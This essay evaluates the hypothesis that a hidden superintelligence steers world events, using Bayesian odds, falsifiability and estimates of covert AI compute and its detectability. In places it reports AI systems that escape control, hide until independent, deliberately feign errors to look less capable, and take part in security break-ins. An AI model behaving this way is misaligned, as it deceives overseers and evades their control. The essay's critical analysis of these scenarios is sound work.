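# Judging the claim that a hidden superintelligence is steering world events

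## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

The hidden-superintelligence hypothesis is the claim that a superintelligence exists, conceals itself and causes some of the events we see. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. The events might be wars, market crashes, election results or the arrival of a new technology. The mind might be a computer program, a visitor from another star or whatever made the universe. Nobody has shown that such a mind exists. The claim is hard to judge because concealment is part of it. A lack of visible traces would count heavily against most claims of this size, but it counts less against this one.

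### Superintelligent, hidden, steering

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creativity in science. He left open what it is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, use a stricter definition in *From AGI to ASI*. They require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In their example, it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman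 level and does nothing else, meets neither definition.

Genewein and colleagues add that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physical law and the limits of computation would still constrain it. Someone who answers every difficulty with "it would be clever enough to manage that" is therefore proposing a god rather than a superintelligence.

"Hidden" can mean that nobody has the means to notice a thing, or that the thing is avoiding notice. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), a survey of scenarios for alien contact, covers both. It also notes that invisible beings with no impact on us are, as far as humanity is concerned, no different from beings that do not exist. The same reasoning applies to machines, and the hidden-superintelligence hypothesis avoids this objection only because the superintelligence is supposed to be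 steering world events.

Steering means pushing the world toward a particular outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which pushes the game toward checkmate however cleverly its human opponent plays. Steering is more than influence, since a drought can influence a war without steering it.

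Steering also requires a goal. The supplement points out that two excellent predictors will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, while two excellent steerers may pursue opposite goals, as skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. So knowing only that a mind is superintelligent tells us almost nothing about which events it would bring about. Anyone who claims that a hidden mind is steering the world but can't name its goal has left out the part of the claim that observation could check.

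### Where the question has come up

On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, one poster started the thread *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* by saying that the forum regularly discussed possible superintelligences but had never systematically discussed whether we already live in the domain of one. The poster asked what the possibilities were, what their probabilities were, and how they should affect our choices. One commenter answered, "Endless, negligible, and not at all," and referred the poster to the standard arguments for atheism. Another disputed the "not at all", since a simulated world might have bugs that its inhabitants could exploit. In a longer reply, a commenter granted that evidence of a powerful hidden agent would have huge implications, but saw no such evidence and recommended that we "file away the thought" until we run into improbable events with no apparent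 likely cause.

The filing is sensible, but improbable events with no apparent cause are a poor trigger. Among eight billion people, such events happen every day, and they would happen without a hidden mind. A commenter elsewhere in the thread came closer to a usable test, proposing that a superintelligence should be detectable through conditions that the world (almost) always meets, because a superintelligence is by definition something that reliably gets its way. The commenter's only candidate was the laws of physics. When the discussion turned to whether any superintelligence had goals closer to human ones, nobody named one.

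By 2025 posters on the same forum had turned to undisclosed AI systems. One asked whether companies might already be secretly testing superhuman agents online, and listed places to look. Another sorted possible hidden systems by owner and guessed a probability for each. *Would we know if AGI is already born?*, a 2026 essay, goes further. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually a machine with roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks; the essay adds consciousness, which the hypothesis does not need.) It describes a machine mind that stays hidden until it no longer depends on any company, government or data centre. The machine could then "quietly nudge human activity in the direction it requires", toward building more data centres, and trade on financial markets to pay for its own hardware.

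### Four versions, and two things that are something else

These discussions run together four claims that differ in where the mind came from:

- A laboratory or a state built it and has kept quiet about it.
- It arose inside, or escaped from, a system whose makers never intended it.
- It came from elsewhere in the universe. The idea that aliens are concealing themselves from us has a name, the zoo hypothesis.
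- It made our world or oversees it, as a god would, or as the operators of a computer simulation would if we lived in one.

What evidence could bear on the claim depends on where the superintelligence supposedly came from. A secret project has staff who could talk, while an escaped system may have no human confidants. Both need human-made chips, electricity and money, and neither can explain events from before there were computers capable of running them. An alien mind might be far older than our species and keep its machinery somewhere else, and an overseer of the whole world would need nothing inside it. Thoroughly inspecting every large data centre on Earth would therefore seriously test only the first two versions. If the inspection found nothing and a believer replied that the superintelligence must be alien, that would be a new hypothesis, which would need its own argument.

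People secretly using known AI are a separate matter. When an intelligence service has a commercial chatbot write its propaganda, people choose the goal and the software is a tool. Such schemes are ordinary conspiracies. Benjamin Dow points out in *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into … conspiracy theories* (The Skeptic, 2026) that organisations do coordinate in secret and conceal damaging information, and that it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding some. He does not think it reasonable to believe that the companies are developing AI in order to destroy jobs and make citizens dependent on a state income. Even if that plot were real, it would be a plot by people, and proof of it would do little to support the claim that a hidden mind is directing them.

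Markets and corporations are the other source of confusion, because writers sometimes describe them as existing superintelligences. Bostrom rules them out. A company or the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but it is not an intellect, and in many fields it performs worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The stock market forecasts short-term share prices across a huge range of firms better than any single person, but this is prediction in a narrow domain, and the market has no goal of its own. Corporations do steer events toward goals, but Genewein and colleagues chose their imaginary team of experts to be about the size of a large corporation or a whole research field, so by their definition a superintelligence must outperform a corporation. If the word is used loosely enough to include corporations,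 the claim becomes true but uninteresting, since nobody doubts that corporations exist or that they affect events.

### What laboratories hold back

As of December 2026, AI laboratories have stronger models than they have released, and they hardly hide it. This claim sounds like the hypothesis but is weaker. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited its results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cited more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies struggle to certify as safe. By 2 December, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was campaigning against this gap. His *Anthropic & OpenAI should release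 their secret internal models* (2026) proposed that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December, the work of an internal model, address the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the geometry of spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report records that the proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also make the broader claim that there are infinitely many.

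The strong claim, that such a system conceals itself and directs events, requires much more than the weak one. The system would have to be a superintelligence, and the people who spoke to Mills judged that the internal models had not reached the point where AI far surpasses human intelligence in almost every field. It would also have to conceal itself from the company, which is different from the company keeping a model in-house and concealing it from the public. And it would have to steer world events. Mills also reports that unreleased models played a part in several security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents are the closest thing to a link between the two claims. One researcher warned that models that become smarter than we are could deceive us successfully. This makes the escape version easier to take seriously than it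 was a few years ago, but an agent whose break-in at one company made the news still falls far short of one that runs elections unnoticed.

### Odds

How far should a piece of evidence move us? The answer depends on three quantities. The *prior probability* is how likely the claim is before we consider that evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence is if a given claim is true. The *likelihood ratio* is the likelihood under the claim divided by the likelihood under a rival, here the rival that no hidden mind is at work. Bayes' rule connects them:

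posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, and posterior odds are the odds after considering the evidence. For example, a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, chosen for simple arithmetic, gives prior odds of 1 to 999. If an event then occurs that is ten times as likely with a hidden superintelligence as without one, the posterior odds are 10 to 999. That is a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1 in 100.

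Counting cases shows why the answer stays so low. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 possible worlds contain the hidden mind, and that the event happens in half of those 100 and in 5 per cent of the other 99,900. The event then happens in 50 worlds with the mind and 4,995 without it, so someone who has just seen the event is almost certainly in a world without the mind.

Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. A second event of equal strength brings them to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9 per cent, and a third brings them to roughly even. Multiplying is valid only if the events are independent under each hypothesis, so three articles about the same strange market move count as one piece of evidence.

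The most common mistake is to consider only one of the two likelihoods in the ratio. Someone who says "This is exactly what a hidden AI would do" may be right about how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, but hasn't considered how likely it is if the claim is false. For example, people are building a great many data centres, which the machine mind in the 2026 essay would want. But data centres are also hugely profitable, according to the essay, so investors would be building them anyway, and the ratio is close to 1. The weak claim about laboratories is about equally poor evidence for the strong one. Developers have to train and test a model before they can sell it, so we should expect unreleased models whether or not any of them is secretly running the world.

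### Falsifiability and auxiliary hypotheses

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count decisively against it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific claim. Odds give a less strict version of the same idea. The probabilities of a complete set of rival outcomes must add up to 100 per cent, so a claim that makes one outcome more likely must make others less likely. In the example above, the event had a 50 per cent chance with the hidden mind and 5 per cent without it. If the event fails to happen, the likelihoods are 50 and 95 per cent, and the odds on the hidden mind fall by nearly half. If the hidden mind would explain war and peace, or boom and crash, equally well, none of these outcomes can count for or against it. Research on aliens has already faced this problem. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) divides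 the zoo hypothesis into a testable form, in which the visitors are not trying to hide and we have not found them yet, and an untestable form, in which they deliberately hide. The paper does not rule out the untestable form, but sets it aside so that quantitative analysis can begin. This is reasonable if the concealment is perfect, but too hasty if the hidden mind also steers events, because steering requires acting on the world, and actions can leave evidence.

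An auxiliary hypothesis is an extra assumption that links a claim to what we should observe, such as "the agent erases its traces". Every serious theory relies on some, and adding one to save a theory can be good science. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune. He later made the same kind of assumption about Mercury, but no such planet was found. Both assumptions were reasonable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet. The 2026 essay passes on a speculation that an awakened machine mind makes foolish mistakes on purpose, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to look duller than it is. Blunders ought to count against a hidden superintelligence, and this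 assumption explains them away without offering any new test. If the defender goes on to treat the blunders as a sign of cunning, contrary evidence is being "reinterpreted as further proof of the plot", as Dow warns. The added assumption also makes the overall claim less probable. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that a hidden superintelligence, if there were one, would have a 1 in 10 chance of playing dumb in this way. The defender now has to argue for both together, which start at 1 in 10,000.

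## Stating the claim so that it rules something out

If the claim that a hidden superintelligence steers world events explains war and peace equally well, neither one is evidence for it. Believers can still mistake the good fit for evidence, because no news ever contradicts the claim.

### Theories that fit every case

In 1919 Karl Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper (1957) recalled that Adler explained the case easily, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler said, "Because of my thousandfold experience." Popper replied that he supposed this new case made the experience thousand-and-one-fold.

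Adler counted every case as support for his theory because he could interpret every case to fit it. Popper also described two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save a child. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime while the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits both men, we can't learn from a man's behaviour whether the theory is right.

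According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper was struck by the contrast between Einstein's theory of relativity and theories such as psychoanalysis. Relativity implied that light bends near massive bodies, which the older physics made very improbable, and the theory would have been in serious trouble if astronomers had found no bending in 1919. Popper thought psychoanalysis could not be tested this way, because its terms were too loose to exclude any behaviour. He thought Marxism did begin with real predictions, but that when these failed, its defenders added assumptions until the theory fitted the facts again.

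Someone who says only that a hidden superintelligence is "behind events" is in Adler's position. Someone who predicted that it would prevent major wars, and who explains after a major war that it must have wanted this one, is in the position of Popper's Marxists, though that person at least started with a testable claim. Popper did not think untestable ideas were worthless, and he allowed that an idea can become testable later, when instruments improve or someone states it more precisely. The claim about a hidden superintelligence can be stated more precisely without new instruments.

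In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, describes a mistake he made. Someone in a chatroom reported that a friend with sudden chest pains had called an ambulance, and that the paramedics had said it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky was puzzled, because he understood that ambulance crews had to take such patients to hospital or the company could face a lawsuit. But he reasoned that doctors had often stayed calm about symptoms that alarmed him, so the paramedics were probably right. The friend turned out to have made the whole thing up. Yudkowsky had explained an event that never happened, and he concluded: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge."

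His mistake suggests an easy test. A skeptic can give a believer six news reports, three of them invented, and ask how the hidden mind brought about each event. Experts fall for fakes too, but a theory with any content should make some of the invented reports look odd. If the believer explains all six with equal ease, the explanations of the real events are worth no more than those of the invented ones.

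### A recipe for any event

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has written out the method by which people produce such explanations. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, gives a recipe that he says will turn any historical event into a conspiracy theory. Suppose that share prices fall by 6 per cent in a day and the newspapers blame a rise in interest rates. With a hidden superintelligence as the culprit, the recipe goes like this:

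1. Treat the accepted account as a cover story. The hidden mind wants us to blame interest rates.
2. If the accepted account already involves a plot, put a deeper plot behind it. Should regulators catch a ring of traders who rigged prices, the hidden mind set the traders up.
3. Collect loose ends. Some shares fell an hour before the announcement. No account of any event is complete, and the more thoroughly people document an event, the more oddities there are to find.
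4. Look for someone who gained. Low prices help buyers, so the hidden mind was buying.
5. Explain the missing evidence. The hidden mind erased it.
6. Turn the contrary evidence round. If trading records show that pension funds did the selling, the hidden mind forged the records.
7. Dismiss the critics as dupes or accomplices.

If prices rise by 6 per cent instead, only the fourth step needs to change, to say that the hidden mind already owned the shares. The recipe can be applied even to a proven conspiracy. Boudry mentions a theory that President Nixon was innocent in the Watergate scandal and that his enemies staged both the break-in and the cover-up.

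Boudry grants that the excuses in the fifth and sixth steps follow naturally from the theory, since real plotters do hide evidence and plant false evidence. He calls the logic of such theories self-sealing because their defenders can read any contrary evidence as part of the deception. This is why the theories are so hard to give up once someone has accepted them.

The recipe also produces too many theories. In a 2013 Gallup poll that Boudry cites, 61 per cent of Americans said that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone in killing President Kennedy. When the pollsters asked who was behind it, 13 per cent named the Mafia, another 13 per cent the federal government, 7 per cent the CIA and 5 per cent Cuba, with smaller groups blaming Vice President Johnson, the Soviet Union and the Ku Klux Klan. If any of these could have covered its tracks, and if any evidence against one of them could be a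 plant by another, the dispute has no end. Boudry expects the opposite pattern from a real conspiracy such as Watergate, where independent lines of evidence pointed to the same people. (His reason is that real plots leave many traces, and a hidden superintelligence might be better at removing them.)

The surplus of possible culprits is worse when the suspects are hidden minds. The fall in share prices might be the work of an escaped American program, a Chinese military one, an alien probe, the operator of a simulation, or two of these working against each other. If ten incompatible culprits were equally probable at the start and fit the event equally well, none of them can have a probability above 10 per cent, even for someone who is certain that one of the ten did it. Boudry notes that asking who gained helps at least a little with human suspects, because we know roughly what the Mafia or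 a government wants. It doesn't help with a mind whose wants are unknown, since such a mind might gain from anything.

Boudry argues against what he describes as the majority view among philosophers, that we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own merits. The recipe shows that a theory's existence is very weak evidence of a plot. People will produce a theory whether or not there was a plot, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The recipe can't show that a particular theory is false, since anyone can also run it on an event that had a real plot behind it.

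Boudry goes further, with the rule of thumb that a conspiracy hypothesis is unfounded once it can survive only by making the conspirators "preternaturally" intelligent and powerful. I don't think this rule is enough to reject the hidden-superintelligence hypothesis at the outset, even though that hypothesis assumes extraordinary intelligence. Boudry objects to intelligence that believers add little by little to rescue a theory from the evidence. Someone who says beforehand how able the hidden mind is, and accepts the consequences, has not done that.

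### The arithmetic of an unrestricted claim

Suppose two countries are quarrelling over a border. An ordinary account, based on the history of such quarrels, gives the percentages in the second column below for the coming year. (The figures are invented.) The rival claim is that a hidden mind, which could want anything, will decide the matter. That claim favours none of the four outcomes, so each gets 25 per cent.

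| Outcome | Ordinary account | Unrestricted claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quarrel drags on | 70% | 25% | 0.36 |
| Negotiators settle it | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| The armies skirmish | 8% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Full war breaks out | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |

If the quarrel drags on, the odds that a hidden mind is steering events fall to about a third of what they were. If war breaks out, which happens much less often, they rise more than twelvefold. If fifty such quarrels turn out as the ordinary account predicts, 35 drag on, 10 end in a settlement, 4 in skirmishes and 1 in war. Multiplying the fifty ratios together, including the one for the war, gives odds about 400 billion times lower than at the start.

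"Loses on average" needs some care here. If the ordinary account is right, the plain average of the ratios, with each weighted by how often its outcome occurs, is exactly 1. But successive ratios multiply, so the average that matters is the geometric one:

0.357^0.70 × 1.25^0.20 × 3.125^0.08 × 12.5^0.02 ≈ 0.59

Each quarrel therefore typically cuts the odds by about two fifths. If all four outcomes were equally common, each quarrel would typically double the odds instead. So the claim is testable once someone has put honest percentages on it. It implies that a quarter of border quarrels turn into full wars every year, which is false.

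A further weakness is that a fair four-sided die would give the same 25 per cent for each outcome. So even a run of wars that counted heavily against the ordinary account would not favour a hidden mind over chance with those odds.

### Why surprising events seem to confirm it

Believers rarely lose the 400 billion, because they rarely apply the claim to quarrels that drag on. Suppose 150 quarrels produce three wars and a believer considers only the wars. Three ratios of 12.5 multiply to about 1,950, which would raise a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 66 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the believer has left out 147 results, most of which count against the claim.

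Anyone who hears from such a believer should ask how likely the believer was to have a war to point to. Under the ordinary account, the chance of at least one war in fifty quarrels is 64 per cent. Under the unrestricted claim, it is almost 100 per cent. The ratio is about 1.6, far below 12.5. With 200 quarrels, the chance under the ordinary account rises to 98 per cent, and the ratio falls to 1.02. World news contains far more than 200 events, so a believer who searches it for something surprising will find it whether or not a hidden mind exists.

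### The agent that makes everything look normal

A defender can keep ordinary events from counting against the claim by saying that the hidden mind makes everything look normal. It lets 70 per cent of quarrels drag on, 20 per cent end in a settlement, and so on. This version uses the same percentages as the ordinary account, so its ratio is 1 for every outcome and the odds don't change. Since no outcome can then support or refute the claim, a defender who adopts this version can't go back to citing wars as evidence.

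One could reasonably propose a mind that usually leaves things alone and occasionally acts, but the percentages given to the possible outcomes must still add up to 100. If the mind intervenes in one quarrel out of a hundred, always to start a war, and the other 99 go their usual way, the chance of war rises from 2 per cent to 2.98 per cent. A war then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.49, and any other outcome lowers them by 1 per cent. The less often the mind is supposed to act, the less ordinary events count against the claim and the less any surprise supports it.

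Under the copying version, a hidden mind could still steer events by keeping the number of wars normal while choosing where they happen. Percentages for all quarrels together would never reveal this, but the claim becomes testable once it states the mind's goal. Suppose someone says that the mind wants wars only in countries that restrict data centres, and suppose half of all quarrels involve such a country. If all the wars fall in that half, the chance of war is 4 per cent there and zero elsewhere. Each war in that half then doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a single war outside it refutes it.

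### Goals and abilities need their own grounds

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the same problem in the argument that living things must have had a designer. To use the human eye as evidence, we need to know how probable such an eye would be if a designer existed, and that depends on what the designer wanted and was able to make. It doesn't help to assume that the designer wanted exactly this eye, because we could have made the same kind of assumption about any other eye, or about no eyes at all. Sober therefore requires support for assumptions about the designer's goals and abilities that doesn't come from the thing we are explaining or from a prior belief in the designer. We have such support for a watch, because we know a good deal about watchmakers.

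Choosing the hidden mind's goal after the event adds no support for the claim, as the border quarrel shows. Suppose the mind always gets its way and has one of four equally likely goals. After war breaks out, the defender says that the mind wanted war. If so, the war was certain, and the ratio appears to be 100 to 2, or 50. But before the war there was only a 1 in 4 chance that war was the goal, so the ratio is a quarter of 50, which is the 12.5 in the table. To claim the full 50, the defender needs grounds for the goal that existed before the war, such as the instructions a program's makers gave it or a record of what it did on other occasions.

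The same applies to abilities. Tests of existing AI systems are independent grounds for saying what a slightly better system could do. Saying that a hidden superintelligence must be able to start wars because it started this one assumes the claim being judged.

*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2011), which Boudry wrote with Bert Leuridan, argues that Sober's rule is too restrictive, because it would also throw out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. They think the design argument is testable, and that it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and unifies the facts poorly. As an example of the everyday reasoning at stake, suppose a woman comes home to a broken window, finds her jewels untouched and her letters missing, and concludes that the burglar wanted the letters. She is probably right, even though she inferred the motive from the crime itself.

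The arithmetic partly settles the dispute. We can infer a goal from an event if we also account for how improbable that goal was beforehand. The woman can estimate this roughly, since people do sometimes steal letters and she may know who would want hers. We have no such record of motives for hidden superintelligences, and the number of possible goals is far larger than four. A defender can still propose a goal after the event, but that goal should start with a very low probability.

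### Predicting a mind smarter than ours

Defenders often reply that nobody can say what a superintelligence would do without being equally intelligent. This is correct about its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to create, takes its main example from Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they knew it would try to win, and a weak player facing it could be confident of losing.

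Arbital adds an imaginary second program, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but your forecast of the result is very different. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, and you should expect to do worse, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

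The unrestricted claim describes something like RandomBlue, a chess player that picks its moves at random. It treats every outcome as equally likely, although a strong player's strength helps us predict the outcome even when we can't predict the moves. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of who will win. A defender can therefore say "It works in ways we can't understand" instead of describing the hidden mind's methods, but can't use that to excuse the mind's failure to get what it supposedly wants.

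Suppose a defender says that the hidden superintelligence wants the border dispute settled this year and has a 90 per cent chance of getting it settled. On the ordinary account, the chance of a settlement is 20 per cent. A settlement would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4.5, and no settlement would divide them by 8. The defender may argue for a lower figure because a superintelligence in hiding sometimes has to give up a result to avoid the risk of exposure. At 60 per cent, a settlement would triple the odds and no settlement would halve them. Either figure is acceptable if the defender chooses it before the year is out.

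The serious objection is that we don't know the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had given it one, but the hidden mind has no publicly known builder. Without knowing the goal, we can predict only that the mind will get whatever it wants, which rules out nothing. There are two partial answers to this objection.

Very different goals call for some of the same means. In Arbital's example, people who found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. A hidden program would likewise need energy and hardware for almost any purpose. But the real case is harder than the example, because power stations and data centres have owners who want them for familiar reasons, while an alien machine has no ordinary explanation.

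The other answer is to infer the goal from past results. Arbital allows this if there is a compact way to describe what the agent's earlier actions brought about. The description has to be compact because any history fits the goal of producing exactly that history. "It wants computing power to grow as fast as possible" is compact, and next year's events could contradict it. Once a defender has inferred a goal from one set of events, it counts as independent grounds for predicting the next set. If a war has led the defender to conclude that the mind wants war in every border quarrel, the defender should expect the next quarrel to end in war with near certainty, compared with 2 per cent on the ordinary account. A defender who instead returns to 25 per cent for each outcome is assuming that the mind picks a new goal every time. The mind might want war in one place and peace in another for the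 sake of some larger aim, but then the defender has to say which places.

### One claim rewritten

The machine mind in the 2026 essay *Would we know if AGI is already born?* quietly nudges people toward whatever it needs. As a claim about the actual world, this has no starting date, no method and no size of effect. If more data centres go up, the mind is nudging, and if fewer do, it is being patient. Here is a version that takes a risk:

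*Since January 2026, a program that no company controls has been trying to increase the world's computing power. It campaigns online under false names, and by doing so wins nine out of ten contested local votes on new data centres.*

The goal has some independent support, since any program needs hardware to run on. There is less support for the ability. Software can write persuasive messages, but "nine out of ten" is a guess, and a defender would need to back it with experiments on how far such messages change votes. The guess can still be used to test the claim. Suppose that councils approved 60 per cent of contested data centres in earlier years. Each new approval then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and each rejection divides them by 4. Over the next twenty votes, sixteen or more approvals would count in favour of the claim and fifteen or fewer against it.

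The defender can now list results that the claim forbids, in the practical sense that any of them would be a good reason to give it up:

- Councils approve twelve or fewer of the next twenty. That would divide the odds by about 500.
- Approvals are no more common where the argument takes place online than where it takes place in village halls.
- The rise in approvals began well before January 2026.
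- Developers' spending on their own campaigns accounts for the whole rise.

The last three are needed because the ordinary account is not the only rival. Eighteen approvals out of twenty would multiply the odds against the old 60 per cent figure by about 92, but developers who had simply become better at campaigning might win just as often, and the approvals would not favour the claim over that explanation. The figure of 92 is also correct only if the votes are independent. If a new national law in favour of data centres shifted all twenty at once, the true ratio would be much smaller. A program that wins council votes need not be a superintelligence, so a defender who wants that conclusion has to add to the claim specific abilities that people and ordinary software lack, and the results those abilities should produce.

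If councils approve only twelve and the defender explains that the program lost on purpose to avoid attention, that new claim needs its own percentages before the next twenty votes. If they approve eighteen, what we should believe still depends on the prior probability we gave the claim. A likelihood ratio of 92 raises a prior of 1 in 100 to about 48 per cent, but a prior of 1 in a million to only about 1 in 11,000.

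## Estimating how likely it is before looking at events

For a superintelligence that people built, or one that escaped from a system they built, we can base the prior probability on evidence rather than on the estimator's temperament. It would need chips, electricity, money and, at least at first, skilled people, and it would have to be well ahead of publicly known AI. We can find out roughly how hard it is to get those resources and that lead in secret. This method doesn't work for aliens or the operators of a simulation, because they need nothing from us.

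### Chips, electricity and money

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Developers measure its size in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs for the leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. Good models can take less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread from December, backslashN (2026) relayed Anthropic's statement that its leading models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement covered only most of the models released this year, so the largest may have used more.

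We can work out what 10^26 operations would take. Epoch AI's *Methodology* credits the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, with about 2 × 10^15 simple (8-bit) operations per second. If the chips spend 40 per cent of their capacity on useful work, which is an assumption, then

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 1.45 million chip-days.

So 14,500 such chips could finish the run in 100 days. They would draw about 12 megawatts at the efficiency of the newest sites, and the site would cost a little under half a billion dollars at Epoch AI's typical price of $38 billion per gigawatt. Training at higher numerical precision would roughly double the number of chips, the power and the cost. Many companies and most governments could afford that. One commenter in the LessWrong thread concluded that covert projects are easier than people had assumed, which seems right for models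 about as capable as today's public ones.

A superintelligence is likely to need much more. Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments and for running the finished model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A hidden project would avoid the expense of serving customers, but it would also have no revenue from them to fund its work.

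A hidden project would also need a lead over the known laboratories. Suppose it is three years ahead entirely because of bigger training runs. At fivefold growth a year, it needs 125 times the computing that went into Grok 4. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts. The training run would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about 20 months. The project would also have to keep building, because the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Better methods could replace some of the hardware. Nesov thinks that methods introduced in 2026 may have cut the computing needed by a factor of three. A secret discovery that cut it by a factor of 125 is conceivable, but the known laboratories are spending billions searching for the same discoveries.

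### What outsiders can see

Data centres are hard to hide because they turn electricity into heat, which they have to get rid of. Epoch AI's staff search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gave almost exactly the same capacity. Data centres normally need air quality permits because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and many local governments put such documents online.

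Keeping a data centre's address secret does little to hide it. When Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The method works abroad too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has a power capacity of 170 megawatts, computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and a cost of $6.4 billion.

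Epoch AI's database still has large gaps. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is not listed yet because the staff concentrate on the largest sites and those that opened in 2024 or later. But they also admit that they can miss sites below 100 megawatts, so a 12-megawatt site could easily escape them, and that Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside, can hold tens of thousands of chips.

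A hidden project could also rent computing power. The contracts that determine who uses a data centre are often secret, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. An escaped program might therefore run on someone else's machines in a publicly known data centre. It would need an account, a plausible business and a way to pay.

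Smugglers can also get chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China illegally through Malaysia. At Epoch AI's prices, that would equip a site of roughly 115 megawatts, so covert purchases on a useful scale do happen. We can't know how many others left no trace in the trade data.

### How far ahead a hidden system could be

Publicly available AI can already do some of what a hidden agent would want to do. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. By studying security fixes that had not yet reached users, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that American adults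 correctly identify images from recent AI models 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. A program with these abilities could break into computers and fake a photograph, but running a war unnoticed would take much more.

Unreleased models are ahead of released ones, and the best evidence suggests a lead of months. OpenAI's Astra was still internal when it produced the mathematical results of August 2026. By 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues were already comparing another company's new model with the "pre-Astra" trend. Astra is only one model, and a laboratory could hold others back for longer.

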